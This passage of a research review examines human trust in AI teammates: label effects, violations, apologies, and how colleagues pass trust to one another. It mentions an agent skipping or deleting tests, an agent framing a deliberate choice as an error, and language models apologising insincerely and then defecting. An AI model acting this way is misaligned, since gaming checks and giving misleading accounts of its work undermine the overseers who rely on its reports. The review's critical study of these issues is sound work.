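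In a second study, 185 people worked in teams of two or three on problem-solving and creative tasks during a three-hour video call. After the first tasks, Vero joined them, played by a member of the research team who followed one of four scripts. One script had only phrases about the task, another had only phrases about teamwork, and a third had both. The fourth had both and also let the player improvise. Participants rated Vero's competence at 4.14 when its script included phrases about the task and at 3.50 when it did not. Phrases about teamwork made less difference to ratings of warmth (3.01 with them and 2.75 without). Improvisation raised both ratings, but the researchers excluded people who suspected that Vero was human, and most of those people had met the improvising version. Because the researchers chose the scripts, these differences are reasonable evidence that what an AI says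 affects how people see it.

Competence again predicted acceptance better than warmth did, and by a wider margin (0.58 against 0.17). Warmth no longer predicted use of the AI's knowledge (0.02). By contrast, Harris-Watson and colleagues cite studies in which people choosing human colleagues preferred a likeable but less able person to an able but unpleasant one.

However, both studies measured receptivity rather than trust as the outcome, and their questionnaires overlap between predictor and outcome. The first study's six-word warmth scale included "trustworthy", so it already contained part of what we would want warmth to explain. In the second study, one of the three acceptance questions asked how confident people were in the teammate's ability to complete tasks. That is almost a question about competence, so it probably inflates the 0.58.

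A designer can also give an AI the outward signs of warmth without improving its work. *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis (Bailey, 2025), examined several such signs. The effects of human-like design and emojis both depended on how reliable the AI was. Human-like design could raise trust, but with an unreliable AI it risked overtrust. An AI that adapted its behaviour to people's social expectations could also gain trust, but misjudging those expectations could cause mistrust and lower performance, and this harm was larger than the benefit. A designer who is unsure how Hanna's team will react to a joke should probably leave it out.

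### Safety warnings as a sign of concern

If a new agent warns Hanna on Thursday that a change in the bank's file format will break refunds on Monday, she learns that it can spot such a problem. She may also conclude that it is looking out for her. Qi and colleagues studied both effects in a survey of 385 employees in fields such as manufacturing, logistics, technology services and energy. These employees had worked routinely with AI systems for at least six months, so their opinions had time to develop.

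The researchers used the term "AI safety voice" for warnings and advice meant to protect people. In the first wave of the survey, employees rated how much AI did things like raise alerts about hazards. They also rated its capability and benevolence, with statements such as "I believe the AI cares about well-being". In the second wave, they rated their willingness to work with AI as part of a team.

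Employees who reported more warnings rated the AI as more capable (coefficient 0.361) and more benevolent (0.372). Both perceptions predicted willingness to work with it (0.342 and 0.280). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an indirect association of 0.124 through capability and 0.104 through benevolence. Together these make up about half of the total association between warnings and willingness (0.450).

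Qi and colleagues describe these results as effects, but the survey cannot show that warnings caused them, because the researchers did not assign some employees to an AI that gives warnings and others to one that does not. They also asked employees for their impressions of the warnings instead of counting them, and someone who already likes the AI may agree with every flattering statement about it. A careful employer that buys good systems could also produce both useful warnings and favourable opinions.

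Having two waves does not solve this, because employees rated the warnings, capability and benevolence in the same wave. The timing is therefore no evidence that the warnings came first. About a quarter of the employees had received no safety warning from an AI in the previous six months, so it is unclear what experience their answers describe.

In the survey, the link between warnings and perceived capability was much stronger among employees who valued the AI's recommendations (0.547) than among those who did not (0.175), and the pattern for benevolence was similar. People may well give an AI no credit for warnings they find useless. But valuing an AI's recommendations is close to thinking it capable, so this result has the same weakness as the others. A better test would give some teams an agent that warns them and other teams the same agent with its warnings switched off.

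### The label "AI" in teams of two

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teaming, cites an earlier review that lists lower trust among the problems of teams with an AI. Lower trust could come from how the AI behaves or from people knowing that it is an AI. These causes are difficult to separate because an AI usually works and writes differently from a person. Georganta and Ulfert designed their team experiments to isolate the effect of knowing that a teammate is an AI.

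In the first experiment, 247 pairs of students from a German university played product developers at a smartphone company. One member of each pair was the designer and the other the software developer. They had to plan a fitness app, with one version for students and one for people over 65, and agree on features such as how often it should send reminders. Each member had information that the other lacked, and they could communicate only by text message. In about half of the pairs, the researchers told both members that the developer was an AI, though a student played the developer in every pair.

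The researchers varied whether the partner was labelled human or AI, but the same writing rules applied in both conditions. Members had to get to know each other, suggest strategies, respond to suggestions, keep the conversation going, show their expertise, and stick to facts rather than emotions. The rules were based on studies of chatbots, and all the developers practised them in a short tutorial, so a designer who believed she had a human partner was chatting with a human who had learned to write like a chatbot.

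They then tested whether the label lowered the designers' trust by making the developer seem less trustworthy. Halfway through the task, designers with an "AI" partner rated that partner's trustworthiness 0.19 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of perceived trustworthiness went with 0.69 points more trust at the end. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

−0.19 × 0.69 ≈ −0.13

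So the label was associated with about an eighth of a point less trust through this route. Georganta and Ulfert had also expected designers to trust an AI less because they felt less similar to it, but this indirect effect was only −0.02 and not significant. The remaining direct effect of −0.10 was not significant either. Together, these effects add up to −0.25, which was significant.

A quarter of a point is a small gap, and the evidence that the label lowers trust by lowering perceived trustworthiness is fragile. The text of the paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for this indirect effect from −0.26 to −0.04, but a table puts the upper end at −0.004. The paper's standard errors fit the table better, so the interval only just excludes zero. Another table gives a correlation of 0.01 between the label and perceived trustworthiness, but a drop of 0.19 points should produce a correlation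 of roughly −0.12. The two figures come from different methods, though that seems unlikely to explain such a discrepancy. Multiplying the two effects also can't show that perceived trustworthiness changed trust, because the researchers randomly assigned only the label. A designer who simply liked her partner may have given high ratings on both questionnaires.

Even if the effect is real, we cannot tell whether the designers thought an AI less able, less honest or less caring. Georganta and Ulfert defined trustworthiness as ability, integrity and benevolence but combined the answers to eight questions into a single score. This matters to a company introducing an agent, because a good track record might reassure people about the agent's ability but not about whose interests it serves.

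A further analysis separated cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds. Only cognitive trust was clearly lower for the "AI". The rule against emotion may partly explain why affective trust was not. If the rules kept human developers from being warm, they had little chance to build the affective trust that might have set them above an AI. The boundary between the two measures is also unclear, because one of Georganta and Ulfert's example statements for cognitive trust is about freely sharing "ideas, feelings, and hopes".

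Students who played an "AI" developer trusted their partners less than students who played a human developer did (3.57 against 3.85). Doubts about machines can hardly explain this, because the partner was a human designer in both cases. The students playing the AI knew their label and may have written more stiffly because of it, or the designers may have treated them with less courtesy. Either way, the label probably changed the conversation as well as the designers' opinion of it.

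### Teams of three

The second experiment added a marketing expert, so each of the 106 teams had two members in human roles and a developer whom the researchers presented as either an AI or a human. This time they mainly studied team trust, meaning members' shared trust in the team as a whole. Georganta and Ulfert expected an "AI" developer to lower trust between individual members and, through that, team trust. They found no significant indirect effect (−0.04, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01). The two kinds of team also did not differ significantly in performance or in how strongly members identified with the team.

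One explanation is that people mind an AI less when another human is present. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that companies could start by introducing AI into teams with at least two people. This advice goes beyond their evidence, because they never compared teams of two and three within one experiment. A significant result in one study and a null result in another are only weak evidence that team size made the difference.

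The experiment with larger teams also had only 106 teams, fewer than half as many as the experiment with pairs, so it was more likely to miss a small gap. The designers and marketing experts had almost the same cognitive trust in an "AI" developer as in a human one. Their affective trust was 0.23 points lower for the "AI". That difference is nearly as large as the overall gap in the pairs, but with so few teams it could easily be due to chance.

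### A newcomer on paper

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, studied trust without any conversation between teammates. They asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine being the marketing expert in a team organising an author's book tour. Participants read short portfolios of their teammates and learned that the team was doing well. Then the data analyst moved to another project, and participants read the replacement's portfolio, which was the same for everyone except that it described either a "data analyst" or a "data analyst AI agent".

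Participants rated the AI newcomer as less trustworthy than the human one (3.75 against 4.02). This time, though, affective trust was lower and cognitive trust was not, the reverse of the pattern in the pairs. The averages from all three studies, on scales from 1 to 5, show how the gaps vary:

| Study | Cognitive trust: AI | Cognitive trust: human | Affective trust: AI | Affective trust: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
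| Teams of two (designers' ratings) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Teams of three (ratings of the developer) | 3.93 | 3.95 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Scenario with a new data analyst | 4.24 | 4.28 | 3.58 | 4.02 |

Only the gap in cognitive trust in the teams of two and the gap in affective trust in the scenario were statistically significant.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the portfolio and the chats gave people different evidence. The portfolio presented the newcomer's skills as facts, so readers had no reason to doubt an AI's competence more than a person's. It contained little about whether the newcomer would care about anyone, so readers may have relied on their general ideas about machines. In the chats, partners had to demonstrate their competence, and the writing rules limited warmth on both sides.

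But the difference between the pairs and the scenario may not need explaining, because the averages and standard deviations suggest it could be chance for either form of trust. All six gaps are in the same direction, so the safer conclusion is that people trusted the "AI" slightly less, without specifying which form of trust was lower.

Despite the lower ratings, participants' choices in the scenario did not differ significantly between the AI and the human newcomer. Participants decided how the team should divide its tasks and how it should respond when the author changed the tour. The options ranged from less trusting ones, such as leaving the division of tasks to a supervisor, to more trusting ones, such as deciding together. This was a weak test. The average choice scored only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most people avoided the trusting options whoever had joined. Leaving the tasks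 to a supervisor also affects the whole team, so someone could choose it without having any view of the new analyst.

### The label in a cooperation game

A game with money at stake gives a better measure of behaviour. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of four, each made up of three people and a program presented as either a human or an AI player. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token contributed therefore returned only 0.375 of a token to the player who gave it, although the group as a whole gained. Contributing made sense only for people who cared about the group or expected others to contribute too, so it was a form of accepted vulnerability.

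The label made almost no difference. Players in groups with an "AI" contributed an estimated 0.40 tokens less per round than players in the other groups, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether any effect was smaller than 5 tokens in either direction and found that it was, though they had not registered this test in advance. They analysed the players as independent of one another, although the players were in about 80 groups and reacted to each other's contributions, so the interval is probably too narrow.

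The label also had little chance to matter in this game. After each round, players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done. The program put in all its tokens every round in some groups and none in others, yet people's average contributions differed by only a few tokens between these groups. Since people hardly reacted to the fourth player's contributions, it is not surprising that its label made little difference. Mutzner and colleagues recognise this and limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can identify individual contributions. In Hanna's team, by contrast, every change carries the name of whoever submitted it.

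Cooperation may also depend on whether the group includes other people. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found less cooperation with machines than with people (a "machine penalty") when participants believed that *all* their partners were machines. In a mixed group, holding back tokens to spite or exploit the AI would also hurt the other people, which may protect cooperation.

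In a survey after the game, ratings of the group's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the two labels. People who had played with an "AI" generally considered it fair, trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. They evidently did not need to see it as a teammate to cooperate.

### Language models as teammates

None of these comparisons used a language model. The programs in the cooperation game followed fixed rules, and Georganta and Ulfert used human players because the AI of the time could not hold a natural conversation. That reason no longer applies, and they recommend that future studies use real chatbots. Researchers have yet to compare current agents with human newcomers in the same jobs, so it is unknown whether the small gap persists, disappears or reverses.

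A study comparing trust in AI and human teammates would have to vary the label separately from whether the teammate is really an AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this outside a team setting in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People described a situation they were facing and received a reply from either a language model or a person, with a label that could be true or false. The model's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Feeling heard is not the same as trust, but it is close to the sense of care that affective trust depends on. If people react to teammates in the same way, a capable AI could earn more trust through its behavior than a human newcomer would, but lose some of it because of its label.

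Field studies of real agents cannot yet show whether people trust a new AI teammate less than a new human one. The users Qadri and colleagues interviewed thought their agent should earn its autonomy gradually, but people often think the same of a new human colleague, and the study had no human newcomers for comparison.

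## What happens to trust when an AI teammate fails or acts against someone's interests?

Hanna's coding agent will eventually do something, or fail to do something, that disappoints the expectations her trust was based on. Researchers call this a trust violation, and they usually sort violations by which quality in the 1995 model they call into question. A teammate violates ability when it can't do what the person expected, benevolence when it doesn't care about the person's interests, and integrity when it breaks a rule or a promise. Experiments can use these categories as long as people judge machines in these terms, whether or not machines can really care or make promises.

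Hanna can rarely tell from the damage alone which kind of violation occurred. A double refund overpays customers by the same amount whether the agent misread the bank's file format or skipped a test it had agreed to run. Experimenters therefore try to keep the loss the same and vary the reason for it.

### Three ways to lose a banker's money

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) used a game called Checkmate. Each of the 44 participants played a banker with $50 of real money. In each of five rounds, the banker lent between $1 and $13 to a runner, who had promised a certain return. The runner then had two minutes to collect boxes in a virtual maze while the banker watched from above. The runner earned more by collecting more boxes, but the banker never saw how much the runner earned and had to accept whatever came back. The runner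 was either a person, who met the participant briefly and then went to another room, or NAO, a small humanoid robot that stayed on a desk nearby.

The runner behaved well in the first two rounds. In rounds three and four, each banker saw one kind of violation:

- For ability, the runner played badly. It ran into buildings and wandered off into areas without boxes.
- For benevolence, the runner played well but for itself. Both players could share the earnings from blue and white boxes, while red boxes paid only the runner, and it mostly collected red ones.
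- For integrity, the runner collected about as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised, for no visible reason.

The banker received the same return in all three cases. After every round, participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 5.

Only the ability violation, playing badly, had a distinct effect. It lowered perceived ability more than the other violations did. Perceived benevolence and integrity also fell, but by similar amounts whatever the runner had done. The bankers lent less money as the game went on, regardless of the kind of violation.

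The experiment's design may partly explain this, because the runner paid back less than it had promised in all three conditions, giving every banker some reason to doubt its integrity. A banker who watched it chase red boxes saw both selfishness and a broken promise. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that benevolence and integrity violations are difficult to separate, and they suspect that skill dominates people's judgements in a game that rewards it. Their result also fits survey evidence that people distinguish an AI's ability from its character but may not distinguish between aspects of its character. Kargarnovin and colleagues report a different pattern in another experiment. Signals of ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with an agent's requests, while integrity cues were less informative.

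Participants rated the robot and the human similarly both before and after the violations, but they lent more money to the robot after the violations. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted the opposite for ability and integrity violations.

This evidence is thin. Two types of partner and three types of violation make six groups, so each group had only about seven people, and Alarcon and colleagues call their sample underpowered. The robot moved and spoke beside the participant while the human sat out of sight, which could have made the robot seem like better company. They also admit that it is strange for a robot to keep money, because it has no use for it. For both partners, the runner's moves in the maze were prerecorded.

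### Does a robot lose more trust than a human?

Researchers disagree about whether a violation damages trust in robots and humans equally. According to the "computers as social actors" view, people apply the social rules they use with each other to machines without thinking, so trust in a robot and a human should fall by about the same amount. The "unique-agent hypothesis" holds that people judge machines by separate standards. In particular, people may react more strongly to a machine's mistakes because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, an expectation psychologists call the perfect automation schema.

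*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarizes a series of Checkmate studies for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with 204 participants in person and 953 online. According to the report's summary, people are biased against robots, and robots lost more trustworthiness than humans after a violation. In one in-person study, the robot's overall trustworthiness did fall further than the human's after violations of ability and benevolence, but not after violations of integrity. In a later online study with the same violations, the human lost more trustworthiness than the robot, but the summary omits this result.

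In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found that ability violations reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while benevolence and integrity violations reduced them more when the partner was human. Overall, people had more negative feelings with a human partner.

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) tested how an honest mistake affects trust. Participants built figures out of blocks, following spoken instructions from a person or a robot in the same room. The instructions in the second of three rounds contained a planted error. Trust fell more sharply when the error came from the person than when it came from the robot.

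| Study and measure | Loses more after an ability violation | After a benevolence violation | After an integrity violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues, ratings | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Alarcon and colleagues, loans | Human | Human | Human |
| Alarcon, in person, overall trustworthiness | Robot | Robot | No difference |
| Alarcon, online, overall trustworthiness | Human | Unclear | No difference |
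| Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, positive feelings | Robot | Human | Human |
| Guo, overall trust | Human | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these differences probably come from what the researchers measured. A banker can rate a person and a robot as equally dishonest and still be angrier with the person. Guo's participants also trusted the human more to begin with, so their trust in the human had further to fall. Online participants never shared a room with either partner, so they missed any effect of having a talking robot on the desk.

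Alarcon argues that robots and humans did equally badly after integrity violations because the banker saw good play followed by a poor return, had no information about why, and so had nothing to interpret using expectations about machines. This is plausible for the ratings, but it does not explain why the same kind of violation hurt people's feelings more when a human committed it. The online study also gave some support to the idea of a perfect automation schema, since participants who tended to think in all-or-nothing terms about automation saw the robot as less benevolent after a violation.

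Chance could account for much of the rest. The studies are also less independent than they look, because most come from one research group and the Air Force report lists the 2022 paper among the project's own publications. They do not support a general claim that machines lose more trust than people. The results on feelings fit a narrower idea, that people mind incompetence more in a machine and bad intentions more in a person, but Guo's result and the online study both go against the part about incompetence.

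### An error or a choice

A selfish robot that hoards boxes is an artificial case. In practice, an AI teammate is more likely to act against someone's interests because it put something else first, such as a deadline. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) simulated this in a military patrol in a computer game.

The 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts who had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner who could detect explosives led the way and spoke to them through a headset. Half of them had a virtual soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot, but an experimenter in the next room controlled both. Early in the mission, the partner steered the scout safely around an explosive. After its next instruction, a blast went off a few metres ahead. The blast did no harm, but the partner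 was supposed to prevent it.

The partner then explained what had happened. In one version it blamed an error, saying "I failed to advise you correctly" because its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said it had chosen to advise the quickest route because they were losing time. In both versions it acknowledged that it had exposed the scout to danger. Every participant played two missions and heard one explanation in each, in varying order.

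Participants rated the partner before the blast, just after it, and again after the explanation. The averages below, on scales from 1 to 5, combine ratings of the soldier and the robot.

| Perception | Explanation | Before the blast | After the blast | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
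| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The blast damaged perceived ability most. After the error explanation, perceived ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After the choice explanation, only ability recovered. Integrity did not change, and benevolence fell another half point. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice.

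After the partner explained the error, its perceived ability regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. Any recovery is surprising, since the partner had just admitted that its equipment was not good enough. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission worked as an apology and showed some awareness of what had gone wrong. In written answers, some participants blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. A simpler possibility is that people calmed down as the mission went on. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot rule this out.

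That gap does not affect the comparison between the two explanations, but their wording does. The partner admitted a failure in one and justified itself in the other, so participants may have reacted to the missing admission as well as to the partner's choice of speed. Kox and colleagues did not include a partner that said it had chosen speed and had been wrong to do so, which would have separated these two effects.

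The researchers had expected the choice to count more against a human and the error more against a robot. Earlier experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues had suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In this study, the pattern was the same for both partners. With 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also game characters whom participants could hear but not answer.

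The drop in perceived benevolence may also have been justified. Participants had learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time, and they should rely on it differently once they know that. Suppose Hanna's agent skips a slow currency test to meet Friday's deadline, and the double refunds follow. These results suggest she would think better of its character if it reported that it overlooked the test than if it reported that it put the deadline first. A vendor that trained agents to win back users' trust could therefore end up training them to describe their choices as errors.

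### Unethical acts

In the patrol, the person doing the rating was also the person at risk. An AI teammate can also harm outsiders without harming its own team. Benevolence in the 1995 model concerns only the person who trusts, so harm to outsiders is mainly relevant to integrity.

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, put 40 teams through three missions in a simulated task environment. Each team had two participants and one autonomous teammate, which acted ethically or unethically in every mission and then gave an apology or a denial. Teams with an unethical teammate had less trust in both the teammate and the team as a whole. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust. The teammate's ethics made no difference to the team's score, and the unethical teammates had shorter times.

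The AI's unethical act mattered to people even though it left the score unchanged. This is better evidence than the maze game offers that people hold an AI to principles and don't judge it only by its usefulness. The link to integrity is still an inference, because Schelble and colleagues measured trust and perceived ethics rather than the three qualities of the 1995 model. A manager who follows only scores and speed would see nothing wrong with an agent that acted this way, and might even prefer it.

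The study was a hard test for an apology because the unethical teammate apologised after the first mission and then behaved unethically in the second and third. Its apologies were worth little by the end, and people who continued to distrust it were right to.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which a human played the AI. Unethical acts affected nearly all the measures of trust. Trust in the AI was back at its first-mission level by the third mission, but participants gave their first ratings after the AI had already acted ethically or unethically. There was therefore no rating of the unethical AI from before it acted unethically, and the return to the first-mission level may only mean that people got used to what the AI did, not that their trust recovered.

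Textor and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, held focus groups with people who had just worked with a simulated AI teammate that violated ethical norms. Participants said they trusted it less, and that its apologies and denials had not changed this, but that they would still trust it to perform tasks. This distinction fits Mayer and colleagues' question, "trust them to do what?" Hanna might let an agent that once deleted a failing test keep writing help pages, but never let it work on tests again.

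Trust after a failure also seems to depend on who is responsible for the AI. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour at that stage, and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they considered it mature, the same act would probably make them lose trust in it. They would want to understand how it had processed the situation before trusting it again, but they doubted that they could understand this. These are a small group's predictions about their own reactions, but they agree with the 1995 model, in which the effect of an outcome depends on how the person explains it.

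### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Repairing trust may be harder than earning it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of failures in online health consultations, gives two reasons. Trust can fall below its starting level after a violation, and the person also has to get over bad feelings and a fear of further harm.

Most experiments test whether a machine can repair trust by apologising, explaining what went wrong, denying responsibility or promising to do better. The best-known result comes from Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who had 240 participants work with a robot coworker that made mistakes and then used one of these strategies. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of the four strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

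The comparison goes a little too far, because the word "fully" leaves room for partial repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so there may not have been time to repair trust before the next one. We also can't tell from a rating taken after the third mistake how a month of good work would affect trust. Full recovery would have been a poor outcome anyway, because a robot that has just failed three times is less reliable than it first appeared. Still, apologies, explanations and promises do seem to become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate, according to earlier research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026).

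The best thing for an AI to say after a single violation depends on the case. *When Robots Say No* summarises work by Sebo and colleagues, who found that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to a lack of competence. Denial is riskier, and *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that it can be less effective than no repair at all. Kox and colleagues note that results for integrity violations are mixed, with some studies finding denial more effective than apology and others finding the reverse. Denial could work better because it leaves some doubt about whether the machine broke a promise, while an apology confirms that it did. But if people don't believe the denial, they may also hold the lie against the machine.

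*Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) examined what people infer from these responses. Participants read short scenarios in which an AI teammate violated trust and then apologised or denied it. When the AI denied wrongdoing, they thought its behaviour was more likely to stay the same. This suggests one way denial could backfire, since a teammate that admits no fault has acknowledged nothing to correct. However, most of Harris's predictions about how such judgements affect sympathy or expectations of change failed. A follow-up with live teams and a person playing the AI had too few participants to be conclusive.

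*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews experiments in which detailed accounts of a failure restored more trust than general acknowledgements, and in which explanations worked even better with an apology. The reason given matters as much as the level of detail. In a navigation task by Bai and Chen, blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting an integrity problem repaired it least. This resembles the difference between the weak sensor and the chosen shortcut in the patrol game. In both cases, an explanation's success doesn't depend on whether it is true.

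*Oops, I Did It Again* cites an experiment in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell further than it did when the robot had said nothing after its first failure. If Hanna's agent has misread the bank's format and nobody has fixed the cause, it should not promise that the error won't happen again.

Actions may repair trust better than words. *Oops, I Did It Again* describes another study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did not react. By the same logic, Hanna would care more that an agent had found every duplicate refund by Saturday noon than that it was sorry. But the finding is harder to apply to payments, because an agent that had just paid people twice might well commit a second violation if it started taking money back without permission.

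In Guo's study, the human or robot apologised before the last round, explained which block had gone wrong and why, and promised to be more careful. It then gave correct instructions. Trust in the robot returned to its initial level, while trust in the human remained slightly below its initial level. Because participants gave their final ratings after the last round, the study can't separate the effect of the apology, explanation and promise from that of the correct instructions. People's willingness to rely on the robot also lagged behind their opinion of it. Their view of its benevolence had moved closer to their view of the human's, but the gap in willingness to rely widened again.

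### Repair by language models

In the experiments on violations above, the partners followed recordings or scripts, or were controlled by a person or a simulation. This is a particular drawback for studying repair, because the experimenter decided both what the machine said after a failure and what it did next, so people could learn nothing about the machine from its apology. A language model produces both the apology and the later behaviour, and the two may or may not be connected.

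Research on this has begun, but it does not yet cover trust in teams. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from language-model chatbots. People broadly preferred apologies that explained the error, although preferences varied with the mistake and the person. This agrees with the work on robots. But each exchange ended with a single scripted apology, and the study measured which kind people preferred, not whether they would depend on the chatbot again.

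*From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language models rather than people. It placed agents in games where something had already gone wrong and recorded whether they apologised and whether they then cooperated or defected. A model could give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then defect. The paper also cites research in which language models apologised superficially, or reversed their position to satisfy a user, without any real underlying change.

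These games did not involve human trust, so the results do not show how a human teammate would respond, but they are relevant to whether that teammate should trust the agent again. Between colleagues, an apology is useful partly because it is awkward to make and embarrassing to contradict later. A language model's apology involves neither difficulty. If people react to it as they reacted to the scripted partners, they may regain trust faster than the agent's conduct warrants.

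A coding agent can also forget its promises, a problem scripted robots never had. If it starts each session with no memory of the last, it can promise on Monday to run the currency test and have no record of it on Tuesday. For Hanna, an effective repair would be to write the rule into the agent's standing instructions or into an automatic check that blocks the merge.

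## How do teammates affect each other's trust in the AI?

Hanna's teammate Joel also works with the coding agent. He may tell her that it misread his instructions twice last week, or he may say nothing and start rewriting its work by hand, which she can see in the code's history. Either could change how closely she reads the agent's next submission, even though neither gives her direct experience of the agent.

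Much of the research on trust in machines pairs one person with one machine, so it leaves out how teammates affect each other's trust. The National Academies committee judged that trust depends partly on reputation and on the talk that creates it, including gossip. It expected these to matter more as AI systems gain autonomy in particular roles. But the model of trust in the committee's report covers only two parties.

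### Trust relations in a team of three

Trust between one person and one AI can run in two directions. When Joel joins Hanna and the agent, there are six, because each of the three can trust the other two, though the agent can do so only in some sense. A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) directions, so adding a second agent would make twelve.

In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) argue that members of a human-AI team develop trust towards individuals, pairs and the team as a whole. Hanna might not trust the agent alone but think that she and the agent make a reliable pair, because she catches what it misses. The two members of a pair can also disagree about how well it works. Joel may believe that he and Hanna work well together, while she finds him careless.

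Ulfert and colleagues propose that AI agents can trust, too. An agent's trust is a quantity it computes, such as the probability that a teammate can do a task. It can base this on its own experience, recommendations and reputation. The agent could use the result to decide whether to ask Hanna or Joel about a rounding rule. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, this would be trust only if the agent had something to lose.

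Ulfert and colleagues include AI members as well as people in their concept of team trust. They searched for research on it and found 186 articles, only four of which addressed trust in the team as a whole or between all its members. Two of the four were experiments. One measured team trust by asking a person about another team member, and the other by asking about the team.

*Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "team trust" to mean two things. One is a single person's trust in the team, which a questionnaire can measure. The other, which the paper calls emergent team trust, is how teammates generally trust one another. Averaging the questionnaire answers does not necessarily measure emergent team trust. If Hanna rates her trust in the team 5 out of 5 and Joel rates his 1, their average is the same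 as if both had answered 3, even though they seriously disagree.

It is also unclear whom people include when they rate "the team". Cohen and colleagues warn that some may leave the AI out because they do not see it as a teammate. But telling them to include it could make the AI seem more like a teammate than it did before the question.

A high team trust score can therefore hide low trust in the AI. In the experiment by Schelble and colleagues in which a person played the AI, the AI's unethical acts damaged trust in it but mostly didn't change trust between the two human teammates. Georganta and Ulfert's null result for team trust in teams of three has the same problem.

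### How one person's trust reaches another

The simplest way teammates affect each other's trust in the AI is by saying what they think of it. Joel tells Hanna that the agent is good with databases, and she gives some weight to his opinion. She can also learn from watching him. If he merges the agent's changes within a minute of receiving them, he evidently isn't reading them, and she may conclude that he has found them safe.

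If Hanna considers Joel careful and knows that he chose this agent over two others, she has a reason to trust it before he says anything about it. Her opinion of him also affects how much she learns from his remarks and actions. A quick merge, for example, is little evidence that the code is good unless the person who merged it is careful.

*TIP* (2023) models this mathematically for teams with several people and several robots. It separates a person's direct experience of a robot from indirect experience, which comes through a teammate. The model weights a teammate's reported trust in the robot by how much the person trusts that teammate. If Hanna trusted Joel half as much as she trusts another engineer, the same report from Joel would count half as much. The researchers tested the model on 15 pairs of people who worked with two drones, and it fitted their trust ratings better when it included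 indirect experience.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) tested the influence of a human teammate more directly in two studies. The first was an online experiment in which people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a body. The second was an incentivized observational study of how people behaved towards an AI with a body. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The relationship disappeared when participants saw the human teammate as less trustworthy.

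The observational study alone could not show that trust passed from one person to the other. Two colleagues who watch the same AI do good work will both tend to trust it, even if they never speak. But if that were the whole explanation, their opinions would agree whether or not they trusted each other. The relationship vanished among colleagues who did not trust each other, which suggests that colleagues do influence each other. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may also come to think less of a colleague who disagrees with them about the AI. The online experiment is less open to this objection if the researchers controlled what the teammate appeared to think.

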